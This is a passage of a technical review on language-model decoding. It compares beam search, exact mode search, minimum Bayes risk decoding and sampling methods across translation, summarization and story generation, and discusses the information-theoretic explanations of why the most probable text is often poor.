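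Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply. Grammar correction improved up to a width of about 10 and then stayed level. Beyond that width, beam search always found the most probable correction, but in every translation task even a width of 500 missed the most probable translation for more than 20% of sentences. The most probable correction held 40% of the total probability on average. For translation, the 1,000 most probable outputs together reached half of the total for only a tiny share of sentences.

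The same relation appeared within each task. Greedy decoding missed the mode somewhat more often for inputs whose human references differed more, with a correlation of 0.24 for translation. The 100 most probable translations of these inputs also held less of the total probability, with a correlation of −0.53. So the number of acceptable outputs seems to matter even when the model and the task stay the same.

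Word inflection is even more restricted, because there is rarely a second right answer. Given the German word "Bruder" and the label "genitive plural", a model should write "Brüder". Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, ran exact search on models for 90 languages. The Transformer's mode was never empty. Greedy decoding found the mode in more than 99% of cases, and exact search raised accuracy only from 90.34% to 90.37%.

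A hidden Markov model, an older type of model, did have empty modes when it had little training data. For Zarma, a West African language with just 56 training examples, the model's mode was empty 81% of the time. Forster and colleagues therefore consider two explanations for the empty modes in translation: the task has many right answers, or the models have too little data to learn it. Their experiments don't show which is correct. Both could be, since a task with more right answers probably needs more examples.

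### How rarely the mode comes up

A translation system's most probable translations can be terrible even when its samples are reasonable. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, studied translation between English and German, Nepali and Sinhala. They drew 1,000 plain samples for each source sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. On separate test sets, the total averaged between 6.9% and 9.1% for German and less than 1% for the other two languages. On average, then, more than 90% of the probability belonged to translations that didn't appear in the 1,000 samples.

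For over 40% of the German test sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. The beam search output was among the samples for fewer than half of the sentences. An empty translation appeared at least once for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the languages, but only 1.2 times on average when it did. A user who drew a few samples would almost never see an empty translation, even where it was the most probable output.

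Eikema and Aziz also compared the samples with human translations of sentences not used in training. The samples were about as long as the human translations and reasonably similar to them in how often they used particular words, word pairs and word orders. Beam search output was usually too short, and its choice of words differed more from the training data. They conclude that researchers had blamed the models for faults that come at least partly from searching for the mode, which they call "essentially arbitrary" because it has so little probability.

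Empty modes appear in several architectures and become more common as the input gets longer, so they have a systematic cause, and "arbitrary" is too strong a word for them. A bad mode is still poor evidence about what a model usually writes. But samples that resemble human text on average can be poor translations individually. On the German test sets, a single plain sample averaged 23.6 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference, while beam search scored 37.1.

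### Choosing the candidate most like the others

Eikema and Aziz recommend a different rule, minimum Bayes risk decoding. It draws a set of samples, measures how similar each one is to the others, and returns the one with the highest average similarity. Engineers had used versions of it in speech recognition and older translation systems.

Suppose a model produces four samples: "A storm hit the coast", "A storm struck the coast", "A storm struck the town" and an empty text. Similarity is measured as the share of words two samples have in common. The second sample shares four of its five words with both the first and the third, and none with the empty text, so its average similarity is 0.53. The first and third average 0.47, and the empty text averages zero. The rule picks the second sample, and would do so even if the empty text had the highest probability.

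Eikema and Aziz point out that searching for the mode is a special case of this rule, in which the measure gives one point for an identical text and none for anything else. Under that measure, "A storm hit the coast" and "A storm struck the coast" add nothing to each other's scores. An empty text's probability isn't split among near-variants, so strict matching favours it.

They tested the rule with 30 samples per sentence and METEOR as the similarity measure. The last column in the table shows the score from choosing, for each sentence, the sample with the highest METEOR score against the human reference, which a working system would not have.

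| Test sentences | Single sample | Beam search | Minimum Bayes risk | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

Minimum Bayes risk decoding beat beam search for the languages with little training data but lost to it for German. These results may overstate its quality, because the same metric was used to choose the translations and to grade them. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, showed that choosing translations with one metric can raise their scores on a closely related one. In their tests, minimum Bayes risk decoding did not generally outperform beam search.

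They also found that the rule inherits the biases of the similarity measure. In German-French translation, its translations averaged 18.0 tokens with one measure and 20.9 with another, compared with 20.2 for human references. Its translations also used common words too often, although less so than those from beam search.

The advantage of minimum Bayes risk decoding was in avoiding strange outputs. Müller and Sennrich put untranslated copies of the source sentence into the training data. When about 10% of the examples were copies, about half of the beam search translations were copies too, compared with fewer than 10% for minimum Bayes risk decoding. Drawing more samples steadily improved the translations from minimum Bayes risk decoding, whereas a wider beam eventually makes beam search worse.

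### Searches on newer models

No one appears to have published an exact search for the most probable answers of a chat model from 2025 or 2026, so it's unknown how often those answers are empty. Such a search could take a great deal of computation. It was feasible on LLaMA-7B partly because an empty answer had a probability of one in 9,000, so the program could discard any less probable partial text from the start. If a current model gives an empty answer a probability of one in a billion, and no long answer is more probable, the search may have to follow up to a billion partial texts at each length.

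Some search methods come close to the most probable text but don't guarantee finding it. *Uncertainty-Guided Optimization on Large Language Model Search Trees* (Grosse, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that estimates how probable the best continuation of each partial text is likely to be, then extends the most promising partial text. On English-German translation with the model T5-large, the method found more probable translations than beam search at every width. But BLEU scores peaked at a width of about 3 and then fell, while the probabilities kept rising. In open-ended writing, the method and beam search both scored 0.33 for diversity, which is low when a text repeats itself, and nucleus sampling scored 0.82.

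Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, trained models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on ARC-AGI, a test in which a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Their depth-first search is guaranteed to find every answer above a fixed probability, usually 9%. The search is quick because at most 11 answers to one version of a puzzle can be that probable. It finds the most probable answer whenever that answer is above the threshold.

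The most probable grid was often, but not always, right. Franzen and colleagues rotated, reflected and recoloured each puzzle and scored every candidate in 16 versions. When they ranked candidates by their highest probability in any version, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 63.5% of 400 puzzles with two guesses. Ranking them by the product of all 16 probabilities raised this to 71.6%. The researchers suggest that a model sometimes has to fill in the first cells before it has worked out the whole grid, so an early mistake can lead to a wrong answer that has a high probability. These wrong answers are full-sized, plausible grids, unlike the empty outputs in translation.

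For the more recent Qwen3 models, Zenn and Geiping used best-of-N as a stand-in for the mode, since it would return the mode if N were large enough. On six sets of questions, best-of-N was not consistently more or less accurate than sampling from the power distribution. But its answers were typically less probable than those samples, so best-of-N can't have come close to the mode.

More recent work searches the same tree of possible texts to estimate the total probability of the bad ones. *BEAVER* (2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to a prompt will satisfy a given rule. The bounds account for rare violations that sampling would seldom reveal. The total probability of violations can be very small even when the most probable response breaks the rule, as it was for the empty translations.

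## Comparisons of search with sampling

Exact search is too slow for everyday use, so most of the evidence about highly probable text comes from a simpler experiment, in which researchers change one model's decoding method and compare the average quality of the output. The best-controlled version is in machine translation, where researchers can widen the beam to find more probable translations without changing the rest of the method.

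### Wider beams in translation

Before neural networks became standard, translation systems assembled sentences from tables of phrases. A wider beam usually improved their translations, with diminishing returns. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that this no longer held for neural systems. They tested systems that a team in Edinburgh had built for eight language pairs, using wider and wider beams. In almost every pair, quality peaked at some width and then fell. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian.

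Length normalization raised the best BLEU score in five of the eight language pairs and moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in nearly all of them, but scores still dropped at larger widths. Koehn and Knowles attributed the decline mainly to length, since wider beams returned shorter translations. Yang, Huang and Ma named the decline in the title of their 2018 paper, *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*.

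Users of narrow beams would hardly notice the curse. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, published scores for four widths on 1,000 sentences from an English–French test set:

| Beam width | BLEU |
|---|---|
| 5 | 36.42 |
| 10 | 36.30 |
| 100 | 32.83 |
| 500 | 14.66 |

The damage also depends heavily on sentence length. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) compared beam widths of 10 and 1,000 in Russian–English translation. The wider beam lowered the score by more than 20 BLEU points on the whole test set but by less than 2 on sentences of up to ten words. The loss nearly disappeared after correcting for length, either by normalizing or by adding a fixed reward for every word. This fits the results of exact search, where the most probable translation of the longest sentences was almost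 always empty.

Short output only partly explains why wide beams produce bad text. *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models* (Cohen and Beck, 2019) found that, across three tasks, the bad outputs of wide beams disproportionately had a few very improbable tokens near the start, followed by tokens that were much more probable given that start.

A made-up example shows how a text unrelated to the source can be the most probable one. Suppose a model is translating a report about a storm. The first word is "The" with probability 0.6, "A" with 0.3, or "Photo" with 0.1. "Photo" begins a picture credit that has nothing to do with the source. After "The" or "A", the text can continue well in several ways, so at each of the next three steps one word has probability 0.4 and two others have 0.3 each. A picture credit follows a fixed formula, so after "Photo"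 each further word has probability 0.95.

| Words so far | Best real translation | Picture credit | Rank of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 3rd |
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.095 | 5th |
| 3 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 2nd |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1st |

The credit ranks lowest after two words, when four partial translations are more probable ("The" with each of its three continuations, and "A" with its best one). A beam of width 4 or less has therefore dropped the credit by then and returns a real translation, while a beam of width 5 keeps the credit and returns it. Both runs use the same model, but the wider search finds a more probable output.

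The credit's unlikely first word lowers its probability only once, and each later word is slightly more probable than its counterpart in the other text. A longer sentence therefore has more words that can make up for an unlikely start. Dividing by length would not help in this example, because both texts have four words. An empty translation is the extreme case, because its only token is the improbable end-of-text token and no later tokens lower its probability further.

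Cohen and Beck found that outputs with this pattern tended to score lower than less probable outputs without it. When they barred beam search from choosing any token far less probable than the best one available at that step, scores no longer declined as beam width increased. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the constraint targets improbable steps directly and does not restrict length.

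Meister, Vieira and Cotterell proposed a closely related remedy. For each token, they measured how much more surprising it was than the most probable token at that step and squared the difference. They then subtracted a multiple of the total from the text's log-probability. Exact search under this score returns the most probable translation when the multiple is zero and the greedy translation when it is very large. With well-chosen values in between, exact search came close to the BLEU score of the best beam search. They also ran beam search with several corrected scores, including a length-normalized one, and all stayed above 35 BLEU at a beam width of 500, while uncorrected beam search fell to 14.66.

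Both remedies suggest that a narrow beam translates well because it drops texts with an improbable opening before their later words can make up for it. However, researchers have tested this on only a few languages. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) points out that earlier studies of beam width mostly covered languages with plenty of training data.

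### Loops and gibberish in open-ended text

Beam search fails in open-ended writing even when the beam is narrow. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 began a plausible sentence about a scientific study, then repeated the name of a Mexican university until the text ended. Plain sampling produced a passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros", cattle that speak a "paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing".

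To measure the first kind of failure, the researchers counted texts that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase of at least two tokens that occurred three or more times in a row. They generated up to 200 tokens per text.

The overall score was HUSE, which combines human ratings with the model's probabilities. Twenty people rated how typical each text seemed, for 200 texts per method. A classifier then used only that rating and the text's probability under the model to separate human from generated text, and HUSE is high when the classifier fails.

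| Source of the text | Texts ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | not reported |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | not reported |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Nucleus sampling, share 0.95 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Human writers | 0.28% | – |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 0.67 |

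The loop counts are the strongest evidence here. Nearly three quarters of greedy texts ended in a loop, compared with about one in 350 human texts. (Each repetition makes the next one more probable, as a later section discusses.) Beam search produces fewer loops than greedy decoding, but Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams reduce looping largely by producing shorter texts. From a width of 64, the search tended to end the text immediately after the prompt, so wide beams in open-ended writing produce the same empty output as exact search does in translation.

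HUSE scores need more careful interpretation because they depend on resemblance to human writing and not on quality alone. Top-k sampling with k = 40 scored 0.19, far below the 0.67 of plain sampling, although Holtzman and colleagues describe the plain samples as clearly the hardest to understand. The top-k score is probably low because text sampled at this setting is much more probable than human writing, so the classifier can identify it even if readers find it fine.

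The high score of nucleus sampling also depends on an adjustment. Nucleus and top-k sampling give most tokens a probability of zero, which reduced their scores to almost nothing in a first attempt. The researchers therefore blended in the model's original distribution with a weight of 0.1 before computing the scores in the table.

Zhang and colleagues compared methods by human preference alone. They tested plain sampling and five settings each of temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling on 48 prompts, with ten samples per setting. Each rater saw five continuations of one prompt, each from a different setting, and labelled them on the same five-step scale as before. The poor results for selective sampling described earlier come from this comparison, which covered almost 10,000 texts and over 38,000 paired ratings.

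Raters used the labels differently, so the researchers kept only the comparisons within each set of five. A text scored +1 against a text with a lower label, −1 against one with a higher label and 0 against one with the same label. A setting's score is the average over all its pairs.

The methods were compared at equal entropy because a setting may get higher ratings just by allowing little variety. Plain sampling had the highest entropy and the lowest rating. The other methods were about equally good at high entropy and differed only at low entropy, where nucleus sampling did best, followed by top-k and then temperature.

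Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results of plain sampling to how models are trained. Training penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no probability to a text that someone wrote, but much less for giving a little probability to many texts that nobody would write. A trained model therefore gives good text adequate probability but also gives some to a lot of bad text, which plain sampling produces in proportion to that probability.

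This ranking supports the rising side of the inverted U, because people prefer the output when the sampler avoids improbable tokens. It is much weaker evidence about the falling side, because the study included greedy decoding (as top-k with k = 1) but not beam search, and a 30-token continuation leaves little room for a repetitive loop.

### Five tasks compared

Beam search had been used successfully in machine translation for years before it was found to work poorly for generating stories. In *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) compared the same decoding methods across five tasks: translation, news summarization, conversational replies, stories written from a prompt, and text written without a prompt. For each method and task except translation, five people rated 200 texts on an eight-point scale. For translation, they used automatic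 scores because earlier work had found crowdworkers' ratings too variable to add much.

The table gives average ratings for summaries and replies, BLEU for translation, and the share of stories that ended in a loop, using Holtzman and colleagues' definition. The stories come from the medium-sized GPT-2.

| Method | German–English translation (BLEU) | Summaries (rating) | Replies (rating) | Stories ending in a loop |
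|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 40.1 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 98.5% |
| Beam search, width 5 | 41.0 | 5.24 | 4.50 | 90.7% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 41.2 | 5.18 | 4.46 | 88.0% |
| Minimum Bayes risk | 40.8 | 3.71 | 3.82 | 0% |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 27.6 | 4.28 | 4.23 | 0.5% |
| Nucleus sampling, share 0.85 | 29.4 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 5.7% |
| Plain sampling | 17.4 | 1.83 | 3.33 | 0.1% |

Search did clearly better than sampling in translation and summarization. Raters even preferred beam search's summaries to human-written ones. In conversation, a variant of beam search that makes its candidates differ more from one another had the highest score (4.69), though it was significantly better than only three of the seven other methods, so its lead over top-k sampling could be due to chance. But in storytelling, raters ranked the worst story from the three sampling methods above the best story from any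 search method for nearly every prompt.

The number of acceptable answers explains much of this order. A sentence has a limited number of good translations, a story prompt has practically unlimited continuations, and summaries and replies fall between. Wiher and colleagues found a stronger preference for search in tasks where the input constrains the output more. The comparison of translation with grammar correction in the previous section also supports this explanation.

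The tasks also differ in other ways. A text must be long enough for a loop to develop, and the stories were much longer than the translated sentences. In every task except storytelling, fewer than 1% of texts ended in a loop. Wang and colleagues give a third possible reason in their survey: beam search suits tasks where the length of the output is fairly predictable. Stories are open-ended, long and unpredictable in length, so these five tasks can't be used to tell which property matters most. Short open-ended texts, such as one-line jokes, and long constrained ones, such as translations of whole documents, would better separate the effects of these properties.

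The conversation ratings may also overstate the quality of search's replies, because people judged each reply alone. Zhang and colleagues observe that "I don't know" is a reasonable reply in most conversations, but a chatbot that says it at every turn is a very poor partner. A method that always picks the safest reply can therefore score well on single replies and still be tedious over a whole conversation.

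Wiher and colleagues found that quality rose with probability in translation and summarization but fell over most of the range in storytelling. The translation result is still compatible with an inverted U, because their widest beam was 10 and, as they note, they could not reach the most probable texts. The decline that Koehn and Knowles measured in translation often begins only at greater widths. Translation and storytelling can therefore both have a turning point. A beam of width 5 produces texts near the peak in translation but far beyond it in storytelling.

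### What else changes with the method

None of these differences in quality can be attributed to probability alone, because the decoding method also changes other properties of the text. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiments, greedy decoding and beam search produced text of almost the same perplexity, but the greedy texts fell into repetitive loops two and a half times as often.

The stories in the five-task comparison give a similar example from sampling. Top-k output had a perplexity of 7.4 and nucleus output 6.3, a modest difference, but nucleus sampling produced about ten times as many loops. Top-k always keeps 30 candidates, while nucleus sampling may keep only one when the model is nearly certain of the next token, a difference that average perplexity can hide. Inside a loop the model is nearly certain of every token, so nucleus sampling with a share of 0.85 can turn into greedy decoding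 when a different token could end the loop.

The decoding method also affects length. Stories from greedy decoding were on average 3.7 times as long as those from beam search with a width of 10. A reader who prefers one to the other may be reacting to the length, the loops, the choice of words or all three. Of these settings, beam width best isolates the effect of probability, but changing it also changes the length.

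The best check remains Zhang and colleagues' test, which compared pairs of equally probable texts and found that two methods still differed in quality.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) compares beam search with four other families of methods on six open models, using 59 settings per model and almost 1.9 million texts. The paper warns that the default settings of a text-generation library can cut off more tokens than the named setting alone would. For example, a run labelled "temperature 0.9" may also include an unreported top-k cutoff, so two studies of the same method may have tested different things.

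### Models trained to follow instructions

The models in these experiments were trained only to predict text or to imitate examples of one task. Today's chat models are further trained to follow instructions and give answers that people like. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024), the usual reference for chat models, compares models before and after such training.

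Shi and colleagues found that the choice of decoding method mattered less after the training. The trained model repeated itself much less, even under greedy decoding. So the loops that ruined the GPT-2 stories depend on the model and its training as well as on the choice of probable tokens.

The three best methods on FActScore, a test that checks the individual claims in a generated text, were all deterministic, meaning they make no random choices. Shi and colleagues suggest that random choices can introduce false statements. For example, if a model gives the right year a probability of 0.7 and splits the rest among several wrong years, greedy decoding always writes the right year, while plain sampling writes a wrong one 30% of the time.

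On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions, several deterministic methods beat every sampling method, but these methods were not searching for the most probable text. One of them, contrastive search, penalizes tokens that repeat what the text already contains. Another, contrastive decoding, favors tokens to which a strong model gives a much higher score than a weak one does. These methods avoid both the randomness of sampling and the dull, repetitive text that a search for high probability can return. Their success is evidence against randomness itself, but we can infer little from it about the quality of the most probable text.

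The evidence from 2025 still favors a narrow beam over a single sample for translation with newer models. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) compared beam search at width 5 with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and further cutoffs. Beam search consistently produced better translations but took significantly longer. The models were small by current standards, with about seven or eight billion parameters.

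Sampling can do as well as search when there is a way to choose among the samples. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) used a translation model of similar size, TowerInstruct-Mistral-7B, to translate from English into German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Best-of-N sampling with ten samples beat beam search with a width of 5 on COMET, an automatic quality score. In translation, best-of-N usually means keeping the candidate that a separate quality model scores highest, whereas the version described earlier keeps the most probable one. The result therefore compares searching for a probable translation with choosing one by its estimated quality.

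The best amount of randomness also depends on whether a system generates one text or picks the best of many. *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) found that a temperature of 1.0, which is plain sampling, was close to optimal for best-of-N translation. A single plain sample was the worst translation in the comparison by Wiher and colleagues, although they used an older model. With many samples and a good judge, bad samples only use up computing time, and variety raises the chance that one sample is excellent. A ranking of decoding methods by the average quality of one text therefore may not hold for a system that generates many and picks one.

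In the calibration experiment, the researchers also trained the model so that its probabilities followed estimated translation quality more closely, then ran the same beam search again. This time beam search performed about as well as best-of-N sampling, with a small fraction of the computation. Since the search procedure had not changed, the earlier problem lay largely in which translations this model gave the highest probabilities.

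## The explanation from information theory

The most probable outcome of a random process can be very unlike its ordinary outcomes, as the coin example in the first section showed. Several researchers use this to explain the inverted U. They propose that good text carries about as much information as a model's average text, and that the most probable texts are bad because they carry too little.

### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

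Meister and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Over 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, which is eleven million times smaller. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads, and together they account for about 8% of the total probability.

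The same comparison can be made using information content, measured in nats. One toss has an entropy of 0.673 nats, so 100 tosses have an entropy of 67.3 nats. A sequence with 60 heads has exactly that information content, while 100 heads in a row have only 51.1 nats. Each tail that replaces a head adds 0.405 nats.

A sequence belongs to the typical set if its information content per toss differs from the entropy per toss by less than a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.042, the typical set for 100 tosses consists of the sequences with 50 to 70 heads, which together have about 97% of the probability. With the same margin, the set has 75% of the probability for 20 tosses and practically all of it for 1,000. A theorem called the asymptotic equipartition property guarantees that the typical set's share of the probability approaches 100% as the sequences get longer, however narrow the margin.

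### From coins to text

The theorem covers processes that are stationary and ergodic. In a stationary process, the chance of the next symbol can depend on the symbols before it, but not on its position in the sequence. In an ergodic process, a single run reveals all the statistics of the process if it is long enough. Coin tosses meet both conditions.

According to Meister and colleagues, most neural language models are neither stationary nor ergodic. They are not stationary because they can use context of any length. They are not ergodic because nothing can follow the end-of-text token, so one text cannot reveal everything the model might write. Without these conditions, the average information per token may never settle on a fixed value, which the definition of the typical set requires. Meister and colleagues therefore use the typical set only as an intuition.

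*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) argues for a related law about the perplexity of any long text that a language model generates. Some such law should hold because a sampled token's information content equals, on average, the entropy of the distribution it came from. Over a long text, the differences tend to cancel, so the average information per token ends up close to the average entropy of those distributions.

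However, those entropies depend on the preceding text. Once a text starts repeating itself in a loop, the model gives each next token a probability close to 1, so both the entropy and the information content are close to zero. The text therefore fits the law, although it is unreadable.

### The expected information hypothesis

Meister and colleagues propose that text people perceive as human-like has an information content close to the entropy of human language. They call this the expected information hypothesis. They argue that people use language to pass on information efficiently and reliably. A text with much more information than usual is hard to process, and one with much less is boring. Quality should therefore peak near the entropy and fall on both sides, forming an inverted U.

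Nobody knows the true entropy of human language, so Meister and colleagues used their models' entropy as an estimate. They drew 100 plain samples for each story prompt or news article and averaged the samples' information content. They then marked an interval of one standard deviation on either side of this average.

For each prompt, they took four good texts, the human-written one and the three machine-written ones that raters had ranked highest. They compared the share of these texts that fell inside the interval with the share of plain samples that did. The share for plain samples would be about 68% if their information contents followed a bell curve. The good texts fell inside significantly more often, at the 1% level. Texts inside the interval also had higher average ratings than texts outside it (p < 0.001).

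The result supports the hypothesis less than it appears to, because very few of the rated texts were improbable enough to lie above the interval. The comparison of ratings therefore mostly confirms that people dislike very probable text, and it can't show that quality peaks at the entropy.

Including the human-written texts also makes the test easier to pass. Training fits a model to human text, so a well-fitted model assigns human text an average information content close to the model's own entropy. A dull story by a person would probably fall inside the interval too. Raters ranked the human texts first for 47% of the prompts and tied for first for another 16%, but the texts' information content could be typical for reasons unrelated to their quality.

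### Choosing words with typical information

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a decoding method in *Locally Typical Sampling*. They acknowledge that plain sampling already draws from the typical set, at least where the theorem holds, and that its output is often incoherent. So they require each word, rather than the text as a whole, to have a typical amount of information given the words before it, because psycholinguistic research suggests that speakers avoid words with very high or very low information.

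At each step, the method computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and ranks the tokens by how close their information content is to that entropy. It keeps tokens, closest first, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, then samples from those. Suppose a text begins "The forecast is for" and the model considers five next words, with an entropy of 1.333.

| Next word | Probability | Information content | Distance from the entropy |
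|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.276 |
| hail | 0.15 | 1.897 | 0.564 |
| rain | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.640 |
| sleet | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.970 |
| frogs | 0.05 | 2.996 | 1.663 |

With a share of 0.2, locally typical sampling keeps only "snow" and discards "rain", the most probable word, as too predictable. Nucleus sampling with the same share keeps only "rain". With a share of 0.8, both methods keep "snow", "hail" and "rain".

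Requiring every token to be typical is different from requiring the whole sequence to be typical. On the biased coin, heads has an information content of 0.511 and tails 0.916, so heads is closer to the entropy of 0.673. If locally typical sampling is set to keep a share of the probability no larger than 0.6, it keeps only heads and returns 100 heads in a row, which is the mode. With a larger share, it keeps both outcomes and is the same as plain sampling.

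Meister and colleagues had five people rate each text from 1 to 5, with 200 texts per method and task. The raters judged stories for fluency, coherence and interest, and summaries for fluency and relevance. The table gives the average ratings, with locally typical sampling at the setting chosen for each task.

| Source of the text | Stories | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Locally typical sampling | 4.15 | 4.32 |
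| Plain sampling | 4.13 | 4.29 |
| Nucleus sampling, share 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.26 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.13 | 4.31 |
| Mirostat, target 3 bits | 4.12 | – |
| Human writers | 4.12 | 4.31 |
| Beam search, width 5 | – | 4.35 |

The standard errors are 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries, about as large as most of the differences, so these ratings are not good evidence that any method is better than the others. The raters also seem to have scored bad text too generously. The plain sample in the paper describes teachers as "knowledgeable in sadistic rec thunking of time stopping magic circle", yet plain samples scored as well as human-written stories.

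The summaries also fit the expected information hypothesis badly. Beam search summaries received the highest average rating, although they contained far less information than human summaries (a perplexity of 1.39 under the model, compared with 10.29).

The better evidence for locally typical sampling concerns repetition. In the stories, many settings of top-k and nucleus sampling repeated words much more than human writers do, while most settings of locally typical sampling came close to the human level. At their best settings, though, locally typical and nucleus sampling repeated words equally often.

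### Holding surprise at a target

Basu and colleagues built Mirostat in 2020 because the predictability of text from top-k and nucleus sampling changes as the text gets longer. When k or p is small, the text grows more predictable until it repeats itself, which they call the boredom trap. When k or p is large, it grows more surprising until it is incoherent, which they call the confusion trap.

Mirostat corrects the drift by feedback. If the target is 3 bits per token, the sampler starts with a threshold of 6 bits, twice the target. It uses this threshold and an estimate of how quickly the probabilities fall from one rank to the next to calculate how many tokens to keep. If it then draws a token with 5 bits, 2 above the target, it lowers the threshold and keeps fewer tokens at the next step. After a token with 1 bit, it raises the threshold. Locally typical sampling doesn't need a set target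 because it uses the entropy of each next-token distribution.

Basu and colleagues also measured repetition in texts of 200 tokens. The share of repeated tokens fell almost in a straight line as information per token rose. This relation was about the same for top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and Mirostat, and changing the temperature didn't affect it. Information content therefore predicts repetition very well, at least for GPT-2 and these sampling methods. But repetition is only one kind of bad writing, and these results don't show whether low information causes it or just accompanies it.

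### Evenly spread information

Beam search looks for text with as little information as possible, which seems to conflict with these ideas. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell explain its success in translation by how evenly it spreads information over the sentence. They draw on the uniform information density hypothesis from cognitive science, according to which speakers prefer whichever available wording spreads information most evenly.

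Their example is the question "How big is the family (that) you cook for?". Without "that", the word "you" both marks the start of a new clause and gives part of its content. Including "that" spreads this information over two words, and many people find the longer sentence better.

In the picture-credit example from the previous section, the four words of the best real translation have information contents of 0.51, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.92. The picture credit has 2.30 for its unlikely first word and only 0.05 for each of the other three. Its total is lower, so exact search picks it over the translation. But nearly all of its information is in the first word, and beam search with a narrow beam drops the credit early because of that word.

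Meister, Vieira and Cotterell added a penalty on surprising words to exact search and varied its strength. Translations in which the information content varied less from word to word had clearly higher BLEU scores. This fits the hypothesis, but penalizing surprising words also makes the information more even, so we can't tell from the correlation whether the evenness or the penalty on surprising words raised the scores.

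Their other penalties come closer to separating the two explanations. One penalized variance in information content within a sentence, and another penalized differences in information content between neighboring words. These are the most direct measures of evenness, yet they performed worst. The authors suggest that this is because neither penalizes high surprise itself. The results therefore support the simpler explanation that beam search helps by avoiding very surprising words. Evenness alone can't be enough anyway, because a repetitive loop is very even, with almost no information in any word.

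*Locally Typical Sampling* offers a reason why beam search works in translation but fails in stories. Translation models usually have low entropy at each step, so the words that carry about the average amount of information are also the most probable, and beam search picks them. In open-ended writing the entropy is higher, and the most probable word often carries much less information than average.

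### Why rarity doesn't explain bad quality

The coin example explains why a sampler almost never returns the mode, but not why readers dislike it. If a player wins a dollar for every head, the sequence of 100 heads is the best possible result, even though it is still far outside the typical set. Whether the mode is good depends on what people value, which the probabilities alone don't determine. In grammar correction and word inflection, for example, the most probable answer is usually right.

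The expected information hypothesis fills this gap with the claim that text with little information bores readers. This is plausible for stories and news articles, where the reader has read the prompt the model was given, so a continuation that copies the prompt is highly predictable to both.

The claim is much less convincing for translation and summarization. The model assigns its probabilities after processing the source, but someone who needs a translation usually can't read the source. A sentence can be nearly certain given the German original and still give an English reader new information. This would explain why people liked very probable summaries in the ratings above.

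### Typical texts that readers dislike

In the large comparison by Zhang and colleagues, raters placed plain sampling last among the standard methods. If quality peaked at the model's entropy, plain sampling should have been one of the best, because the entropy is defined as the average information content of plain samples.

The rating curve also supports this. For the prompt where 99.5% of plain samples fall below the turning point, the best text would be much more probable than the model's average text. But that prompt is a striking case, and the share varies widely between prompts. The low ranking of plain sampling is firmer evidence because it covers 48 prompts.

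Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of equally probable texts and found that people still preferred samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 to plain samples. No hypothesis based only on a text's total information can explain that preference. Plain samples do scatter around the entropy, so many of them have too much or too little information, but this scatter can be at most part of the explanation.

### Models with more entropy than human text

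A better reply to this objection is that the hypothesis refers to the entropy of human language, and a model's entropy can be considerably higher. When it is, plain samples are typical of the model but have too much information by human standards. Ahmed and Singh (2026) give this reply in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, where they call the conflict the "typical set paradox".

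A small error in a model's probabilities can raise the entropy of its output much more than it worsens its predictions. Suppose a human writer chooses each word from 20 equally probable words, so the entropy is 2.996 per word. A model gives those words 99% of the probability and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the rest of a 50,000-word vocabulary. Its log loss, the average information content it assigns to each word of the human text, is 3.006, only 0.010 above the ideal. But the entropy of its own output is 3.130, which is 0.134 too high. The entropy is higher because the model sometimes uses the other words, each of which has very high information content. The human writer never uses them, so the log loss barely changes.

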